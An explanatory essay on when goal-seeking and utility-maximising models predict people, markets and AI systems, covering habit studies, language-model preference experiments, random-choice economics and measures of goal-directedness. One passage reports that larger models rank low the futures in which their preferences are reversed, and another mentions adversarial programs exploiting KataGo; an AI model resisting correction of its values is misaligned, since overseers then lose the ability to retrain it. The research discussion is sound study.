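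Economists could explain any change this way, since nobody can observe units of appreciation. But the approach makes predictions if people look ahead. In a related theory of addiction, smokers expect that smoking now will make them want cigarettes more later, so they should cut down as soon as they learn that next year's price will rise. Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy reported evidence of this in 1994, although it does not show that smokers have the same tastes as everyone else.

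Stigler and Becker's method works best when someone gets better at obtaining a benefit they already wanted. It is less convincing for Mill's miser, who gives up the things that money could buy. If he would keep hoarding after he had plenty of security and status, it is simpler to say that he now wants money for its own sake than to say that he always wanted security or status. The more general we make the supposedly fixed goal, the less it helps us predict what someone will do.

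### Planning, habit and attention

A person may have stable goals and still not consult them when acting. Psychologists distinguish planning, which uses a model of what each action will lead to, from habit, which repeats actions that have paid off before. A simple model of habit stores a value V for each action and updates it after every reward r:

new V = old V + a(r − old V),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the stored value of pressing is 10. The food then becomes associated with illness, so the rat no longer wants it. A rat that plans will see that pressing leads to unwanted food and stop at once. A rat that relies on stored values still assigns 10 to pressing. If a = 0.2 and the food is now worth 0, the value falls to 8 after one more rewarded press and to 6.4 after two.

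In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams tested this by making rats ill after they ate the food, then letting them press the lever, which no longer delivered any. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The first group seems to have pressed to get the food, while the second seems to have pressed out of a habit, formed through long practice, that no longer depended on wanting it.

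It is less clear how easily practice has the same effect in people. A 2009 study found a similar result, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it. Other experiments, including one by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in 2011, suggest that people combine planning with learning from past rewards in the same task.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest stored value can be perfectly consistent without aiming at anything. An agent can also pursue goals inconsistently. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each option. Support for the options builds up until one reaches a threshold, and the person chooses it.

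Suppose someone is considering a job that pays well but would take them away from friends. They accept if they happen to think mostly about the salary and refuse if they think mostly about their friends. Under time pressure the threshold for deciding is lower, so whatever they favoured at the start has more influence. The values they set on money and friendship can stay fixed even though their choices vary. The post points out that treating these values as fixed is a limitation of the theory, because real people's values change too.

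### How consistent are language models?

Researchers have used similar methods to study language models. A model's preference here means a tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not the model feels anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. A utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triplets of outcomes, and their rankings of lotteries came closer to expected utility than those of smaller models.

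The rankings partly depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, and found that its rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and several wordings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found unequal values when they forced GPT-4o to favour one country, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. Being indifferent between countries is consistent, so this result counts more against the particular values that Mazeika and colleagues inferred than against the claim that GPT-4o's preferences are consistent.

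Other tests have found less stability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models chose between sooner and later rewards. Several model families often changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options, especially over horizons of one to five years.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. When choosing among questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (a correlation of −0.67). The evidence is weaker for professional tasks, where the trend was no longer statistically significant after excluding models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

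The cycles that remain may come from several rankings within one model. Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time:

A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A, and C ≻ A ≻ B.

Suppose an agent has three rankings of the same options, ABC, BCA and CAB, and picks one at random for each choice. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although every ranking is transitive. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They found that random errors around a single ranking could not explain the cycles in the models' choices, and that a mixture of rankings often predicted those choices better. But the same kind of inconsistency appeared when the models compared the populations of cities, so it need not reflect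 conflicting values. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture used one ranking in three of the four tasks and several in the fourth, which involved jokes.

### Do the rankings guide what models do?

A consistent ranking can also be easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Without such retraining, larger models tended to give low rankings to futures in which their preferences were reversed. This suggests that they prefer to keep their current values, but it doesn't show that they would act to protect them.

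Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models' rankings predicted 94% of their further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

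The models could have done better, because when they were directly urged to try hard, the judges preferred their work 77% of the time. They may have given little weight to an imaginary sponsor's promise, so the experiment does not show that their preferences never affect their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But ranking an outcome is much closer to answering a question about it than to working to bring it about. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preferences models expressed when asked directly did not consistently explain how they played strategic games.

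Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias, while a model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same error, all from variance. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

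These results make it less likely that the models failed because they consistently pursued a wrong goal. But a model's answers can vary even when its goal doesn't. A student trying to solve an equation may make a different slip each time, and a model can do the same on the tasks Hägele and colleagues used, most of which had known right answers.

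## When is the utility-maximiser model a useful approximation?

A utility function can be a useful model of a person, but never an exact one, because people contradict themselves, form habits and change their goals. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot but plays as if they did, because anyone whose shots were far from the best would not be an expert. Friedman thought that businesses could likewise be treated as if they maximised profits, since those that fell too far short of the maximum would fail.

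He added that a theory must specify where it works. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a metal ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

### Right for the wrong reason

A prediction based on the wrong mechanism can fail when circumstances change. Suppose a shop always charges twice what an item costs it. It buys lamps for $5, and at a price of p dollars it sells 1,000/p² of them a week. Its weekly profit, (p − 5) × 1,000/p², is highest at p = 10, which is what it charges. If the cost rises to $6, the most profitable price is $12, which is again what it charges. An economist who assumes that the shop maximises profit will predict both prices correctly, even though the shop is only doubling its costs.

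Then a rival opens nearby and customers become more sensitive to price, so the shop now sells 10,000/p³ lamps a week. At $10 it still sells ten. But for a lamp that costs the shop $5, the best price is now $7.50, which would raise the weekly profit from $50 to about $59. The economist predicts a price cut, but the shop keeps setting its price at twice the cost, so the lamp stays at $10.

The prediction may come true later, if the owner experiments with prices or a better-run shop takes over. Friedman's argument from business failure therefore gives much more support to predictions about firms that have had time to adjust than to predictions about next week.

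The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar test for minds. We can predict an alarm clock from its physics, or more easily from its design, by assuming it will ring at the set time. For a chess program, it is easier still to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

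The intentional stance requires less than expected-utility theory. If a friend wants to catch the nine o'clock train, we can predict without assigning numbers that she will leave home in time. To predict whether she would pay $20 for a taxi that raises her chance of catching it from 50% to 90%, we need to know how much catching it matters to her compared with the money.

### A crowd of random shoppers

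A group can behave like a utility maximiser even if none of its members does. In 1962 Gary Becker showed this for shoppers who choose at random. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, works through the argument with two goods.

Suppose that each shopper has $100 to spend on coffee at $2 a packet and bread at $1 a loaf. Each picks a share of the money to spend on coffee, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The average share is one half, so the average purchase is 25 packets. If the price of coffee falls to $1, the average rises to 50, and if it goes up to $4, the average falls to 12.5. In general, with income I and price p, the average is

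x = I/(2p).

Someone with the utility function ln x + ln y, where x is coffee and y is bread, would buy exactly this much, because they always spend half their money on each. Peck (2006) shows that the crowd still resembles a utility maximiser if some shares are more likely than others, as long as prices and income don't affect the pattern of shares. If the average share for coffee is 30%, the crowd resembles a person with the function 0.3 ln x + 0.7 ln y.

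The individual shoppers do not behave like such a person. When the price of coffee falls from $2 to $1, someone who used to buy x packets has an x/100 chance of now buying fewer. The average x was 25, so about a quarter of shoppers buy less when the price falls. In a simulation by Peck, 4 of 14 individuals bought less, while the group's average rose from about 23 packets to 43.

In a stricter test, each shopper loses $25 when the price of a packet falls to $1, so the old average purchase of 25 packets and 50 loaves is still just affordable. The new average is 75/2 = 37.5 packets, which a utility maximiser might well choose. But a shopper who bought more than 25 packets before and buys fewer than 25 now fails GARP, the consistency test. Each shopper has a ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 chance of doing so.

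Becker offered his result as support for the economist's usual assumptions. But *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) argues that if random shoppers also buy less, on average, when prices rise, then Friedman's own test gives no reason to prefer the assumption that people are rational. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), adds that it is strange to keep an assumption because it makes no difference, and that this one does make a difference to claims about welfare. If people choose at random, we can't infer from their spending half their money on coffee how much good the coffee does them.

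However, random choice matches utility maximisation only for some predictions. Econlib notes that Becker's argument works only when a change affects what people can choose. If a newspaper reports that a brand of coffee is contaminated, real shoppers would stop buying it, but random shoppers would continue because prices and incomes stay the same. Real shoppers also don't spend half their money on salt when the only other good is bread. A test of whether people maximise utility should therefore look for behaviour that a budget alone would not produce. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use Becker's random choosers as the rival hypothesis, much as Andreoni and Miller compared their givers with simulated random ones.

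### A market of random traders

Becker's shoppers take prices as given. The economist Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that nothing would make prices change unless someone in the market acted with a purpose. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much a market depends on purposeful traders by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers.

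They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of $3, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, which yields (10 − 3) + (8 − 5) = $10. If instead the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $5 seller and the $4 buyer with the $3 seller, the gains are 1 + 3 + 1 = $5, and efficiency is 50%.

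Some of the programs could bid or ask any amount, and achieved about 78% of the possible gains on average. Others were equally random but could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, and achieved about 99%. Human traders achieved about 98%. The restriction helps partly because it rules out trades that lose money. It also helps because, under the auction's rules, sellers with lower costs usually sell before a seller whose cost is $9, who can never ask for less than that.

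An economist who assumed that these traders were maximising profit would predict the market's efficiency almost perfectly, even though none of them is doing so. The high efficiency also depends on the auction's rules. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each sale cancels all outstanding bids and offers, and traders then make new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that when the old bids and offers remain, the restriction on losses no longer guarantees high efficiency, and learning by the traders becomes much more valuable. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' prices can settle well away from the level at which supply equals demand. So a model's success in predicting one result, such as total gains, does not justify trusting it to predict another, such as prices.

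### How well does the model predict individuals?

The errors of random shoppers cancel out in an average, but this doesn't help predict what one person will choose. In 2021 the psychologist Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a very large test of theories of risky choice, using people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. Earlier researchers had usually chosen a formula for the utility function and fitted it to the data. Peterson and colleagues used machine learning to search for the best function of any shape, and did the same for rival theories.

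Even with the best utility function, expected-utility theory predicted less well than theories in which people also distort probabilities. The best known of these is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, proposed in 1979. It multiplies each outcome's value by a decision weight, which typically exceeds small probabilities and falls below large ones.

These weights can explain the common-ratio effect. Suppose a person values 4,000 pounds at 1 and 3,000 pounds at 0.78, and gives probabilities of 80%, 25% and 20% the weights 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. A certain 3,000 is worth 0.78 and an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61, so the person takes the certain prize. But a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23 and a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26, so the person now tries for the larger prize. With undistorted probabilities, the person would try for the larger prize both times, since it would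 be worth 0.80 against 0.78 in the first choice and 0.20 against 0.195 in the second.

Peterson and colleagues' most accurate models let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. This is a more serious departure from expected utility, because a gamble then has no fixed value.

How far expected utility falls short depends on the person. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme fitted expected utility and several alternative models to the choices of 80 people, and for 39% of them no alternative was significantly better. In 2010 Adrian Bruhin and colleagues classified about a fifth of their subjects as close to maximising the expected amount of money, and the rest as distorting probabilities. Probability distortion seems to be the most useful single addition to the model for simple gambles. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues calculated in 2022 that, for the average value people set on such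 gambles, prospect theory captures about 95% of the predictable variation that expected money value misses.

Expected value remains a good starting point for predicting choices. Ido Erev and colleagues ran a contest, reported in 2017, in which researchers submitted models to predict choices in new problems. The most successful models began with the average payoff and added four tendencies: pessimism, treating outcomes as equally likely, attention to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and a wish to avoid immediate regret. Ori Plonsky and colleagues later fed this theory into a machine-learning model, which predicted the choices in Peterson's data better than neural networks trained on the data alone.

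Newer models cover far more than gambles. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models. But when critics replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original question. Like the economist watching the shop, it predicted well until the situation changed in a way its method did not capture.

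Thaler (2016) argues that economists have used one theory both to describe the best choice and to predict what people actually choose. He would keep expected utility for the first purpose and build separate theories from data for the second. An adviser helping someone choose a pension needs both kinds of theory, to identify the best pension and to allow for the mistakes the person is likely to make.

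### When is a goal the shorter description?

Some utility function fits even Shah's twitching robot, so we need a way to decide when a goal is worth attributing. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests comparing the lengths of descriptions. A short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the world and then works out which action best serves a goal of twitching exactly as the robot does would be longer and no more accurate.

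A robot might carry parcels around a warehouse with 400 floor squares and 20 delivery points, moving in any of four directions from each square. A complete list of its behaviour must give a direction for every pair of square and delivery point, which makes 400 × 20 = 8,000 entries. Picking one of four directions takes two bits (two yes-or-no answers), so the list takes 16,000 bits.

Suppose the robot nearly always takes the shortest route. We could instead describe its beliefs with a map, using one bit per square to record whether the robot thinks there is an obstacle there, and its goal with a rule for finding the shortest route to the delivery point. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the map and rule together take 1,400. Each exception to the shortest route adds about 15 bits, 13 to identify which of the 8,000 situations it concerns and 2 to give the direction. With 100 exceptions, the description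 takes 2,900 bits, still far fewer than the list, but with about 1,000 exceptions it is no shorter than the list.

Specifying beliefs separately can shorten the description even more. If the robot wrongly believes one square is blocked, it may make hundreds of detours, and changing a single bit in its map explains them all.

Fernandez also considers a more practical test, which is whether assuming a goal lets the observer predict behaviour well with less effort. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to work out how to win. The result of this test depends on what the observer knows. In a reply to the post, Shah said that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is trying to do something, but that this gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. The length test depends less on the observer,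 but it still depends on the programming language. The lengths in two languages can differ by a fixed amount, which matters mainly when the record of behaviour is short.

Another commenter pointed out that to find out whether a goal gives the shortest description of a system, we may have to work out how the system behaves in many situations. If we can do that, we may already know whether it will do what we were worried about.

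### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it pursues a goal than if we assume that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese, and moves towards it 80% of the time.

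They first choose what to measure. The position of the cheese is what the mouse can observe, the mouse's movement is the decision, and getting the cheese is the target. They then propose a utility function equal to 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so the next step is to predict how mice of every level of skill would behave. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, because anything less random would build in an extra assumption. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence their name for the method, maximum entropy goal-directedness.) In this example, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is

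e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably.

They then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. To match 80%, e^(2β) must equal 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The last step is to score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score for a coin flip:

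0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score measures the evidence per trial that the mouse seeks cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten scores 0.19, and this record is about e^(10 × 0.19), or seven, times as probable if the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time as it is if the mouse moves at random.

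Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, which is correct because the unit of utility is arbitrary. A system also scores 0 for any target it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such reliable avoidance is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases.

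If we don't know the utility function, we can try every function of the target and keep the highest score. But if the target includes the system's own actions, every predictable system gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's recipe always works. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against using the text a language model writes as the target when measuring its goal-directedness.

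The researchers tested the method on simulated agents crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff. As the agents acted more randomly, their scores fell. When they enlarged the goal area, optimal agents also got lower scores for reaching it, since reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the area, as if that part were their goal.

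This shows that the best-fitting goal may not be the real one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can't reliably distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. If a mouse's actions affect its winter survival only through how much cheese it stores, its score for storing cheese is at least as high as its score for surviving. Giving the mouse another way to survive could show whether it wants cheese or survival for its own sake.

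*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways to generate a pattern of behaviour. The first picks the behaviour at random, and the second picks a random goal that rewards only a few situations, then acts almost as well as possible for that goal. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. If the goal-based process produces a given pattern once in a thousand tries, it is about a thousand times as likely to produce that pattern as random choice is. In small simulations, behaviour for which this ratio was high tended to keep more situations within reach and less often stayed in one place.

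### Does the observer decide?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any such measure shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, not an objective property of the system. They ask what the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want to eat now or to have food for later. All of these goals predict the same run down the corridor.

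A formal result supports part of their case. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system can be interpreted as having a goal and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial, and that there is generally more than one such interpretation. For example, a mouse that always runs left could be interpreted as wanting cheese that it believes is on the left, or as fearing a cat that it believes is on the right.

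Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

They also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring goals from raw weights, but the networks only classified data points, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that plan.

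Observers choose the target and the situations, but the mouse's score of 0.19 then depends on what the mouse does, and anyone who repeats the measurement should get the same number. New situations can also settle some disagreements about the mouse's goal. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs to it, it does not want only cheese. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a low score may mean only that the observer picked the wrong target, and that a system's score can change when its surroundings do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

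### Conditions that favour the model

The shop's doubling rule was the best one until a rival opened, so the model works better in stable surroundings. Even very skilled systems can choose badly when conditions become unfamiliar. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The programs eventually won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged, even though they played too badly to beat human amateurs.

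Feedback allows a habit or a rule of thumb to approach the best choice. A billiard player, for example, sees at once where the ball goes. In a 2003 study, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card fair an item and offered to exchange it for another of similar value. Inexperienced people usually kept the item they were given, whereas experienced dealers exchanged it about as often as they would if owning it made no difference to them.

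High stakes give people a reason to think harder, but thinking harder helps only if they know how to find a better answer. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to questions that people often get wrong. The students took about 40% longer than they did for small rewards, but their answers hardly improved.

The model is also useful only if it includes few goals. If someone cares only about price, we can predict that they will buy the cheaper of two lamps without estimating anything. If they also care about looks, quality, the environment and supporting local shops, we have to estimate how much they would pay for each of these four things, and each amount may shift with whatever they are thinking about.

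Competition can make up for a lack of thought by removing those who perform badly, but it only removes those who do worse than their rivals. If every shop in town sets its prices at double its costs, they may all survive, though none of them will charge the most profitable price.

Finally, small errors add up over time. If a model predicts each of a person's choices correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all 20 choices in a series correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Goals also have more time to change over a longer series. But the final result can still be easier to predict than the steps. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't foresee the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure who will win.

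### A chess program, a shopper and a donor

| | Chess program | Grocery shopper | Charitable donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The rules never change | Prices and products change slowly | Causes and appeals vary widely |
| Feedback | A result after every game | Quick for taste, poor for money wasted | Donors seldom see what a gift achieved |
| Stakes | The result decides which version developers keep | Small for each purchase | Often large for the recipient, smaller for the donor |
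| Goals | One | Several | Many, including self-image |
| Competition | Developers discard weaker versions | Little | Little |
| Horizon | One game | About a week | Sometimes years |

The chess program meets nearly all the conditions. If we assume that it wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen and avoid checkmate. It will not try to stop its opponent from switching it off in the middle of a winning game, although the same assumption might lead us to predict that it would. It chooses only among legal moves, and its calculations do not include being switched off. The model can also fail on the board when a consequence lies beyond the moves the program searches. An early program that looked a fixed number of moves ahead might sacrifice a pawn to delay the loss of its queen until just after the last move it searched, and then lose the queen anyway.

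The utility-maximiser model predicts that the shopper will usually buy less coffee when its price rises. Becker's model of random shoppers predicts the same, so a better test is whether the shopper responds to the full price however the shop displays it. In the United States, shops usually add sales tax at the till. In a 2009 study, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft labelled products in a supermarket with their tax-inclusive prices. Sales of those products fell by about 8%, even though shoppers had been paying the same tax all along. A shopper who had already taken the tax into account would have had no reason to buy less.

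The donor meets the fewest conditions. In a 2007 study, Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to more than 50,000 previous donors to an American charity. Some letters included an offer from another donor to match each gift, at $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. Offering a match raised the amount received per letter by 19%, but the larger matches raised no more than the $1 match did. With a $1 match, the donor pays 50 cents for each dollar the charity receives, and with a $3 match, 25 cents. Someone who wanted the charity to have more money, and whose own gift was tiny compared with its budget, should have given more at the lower price.
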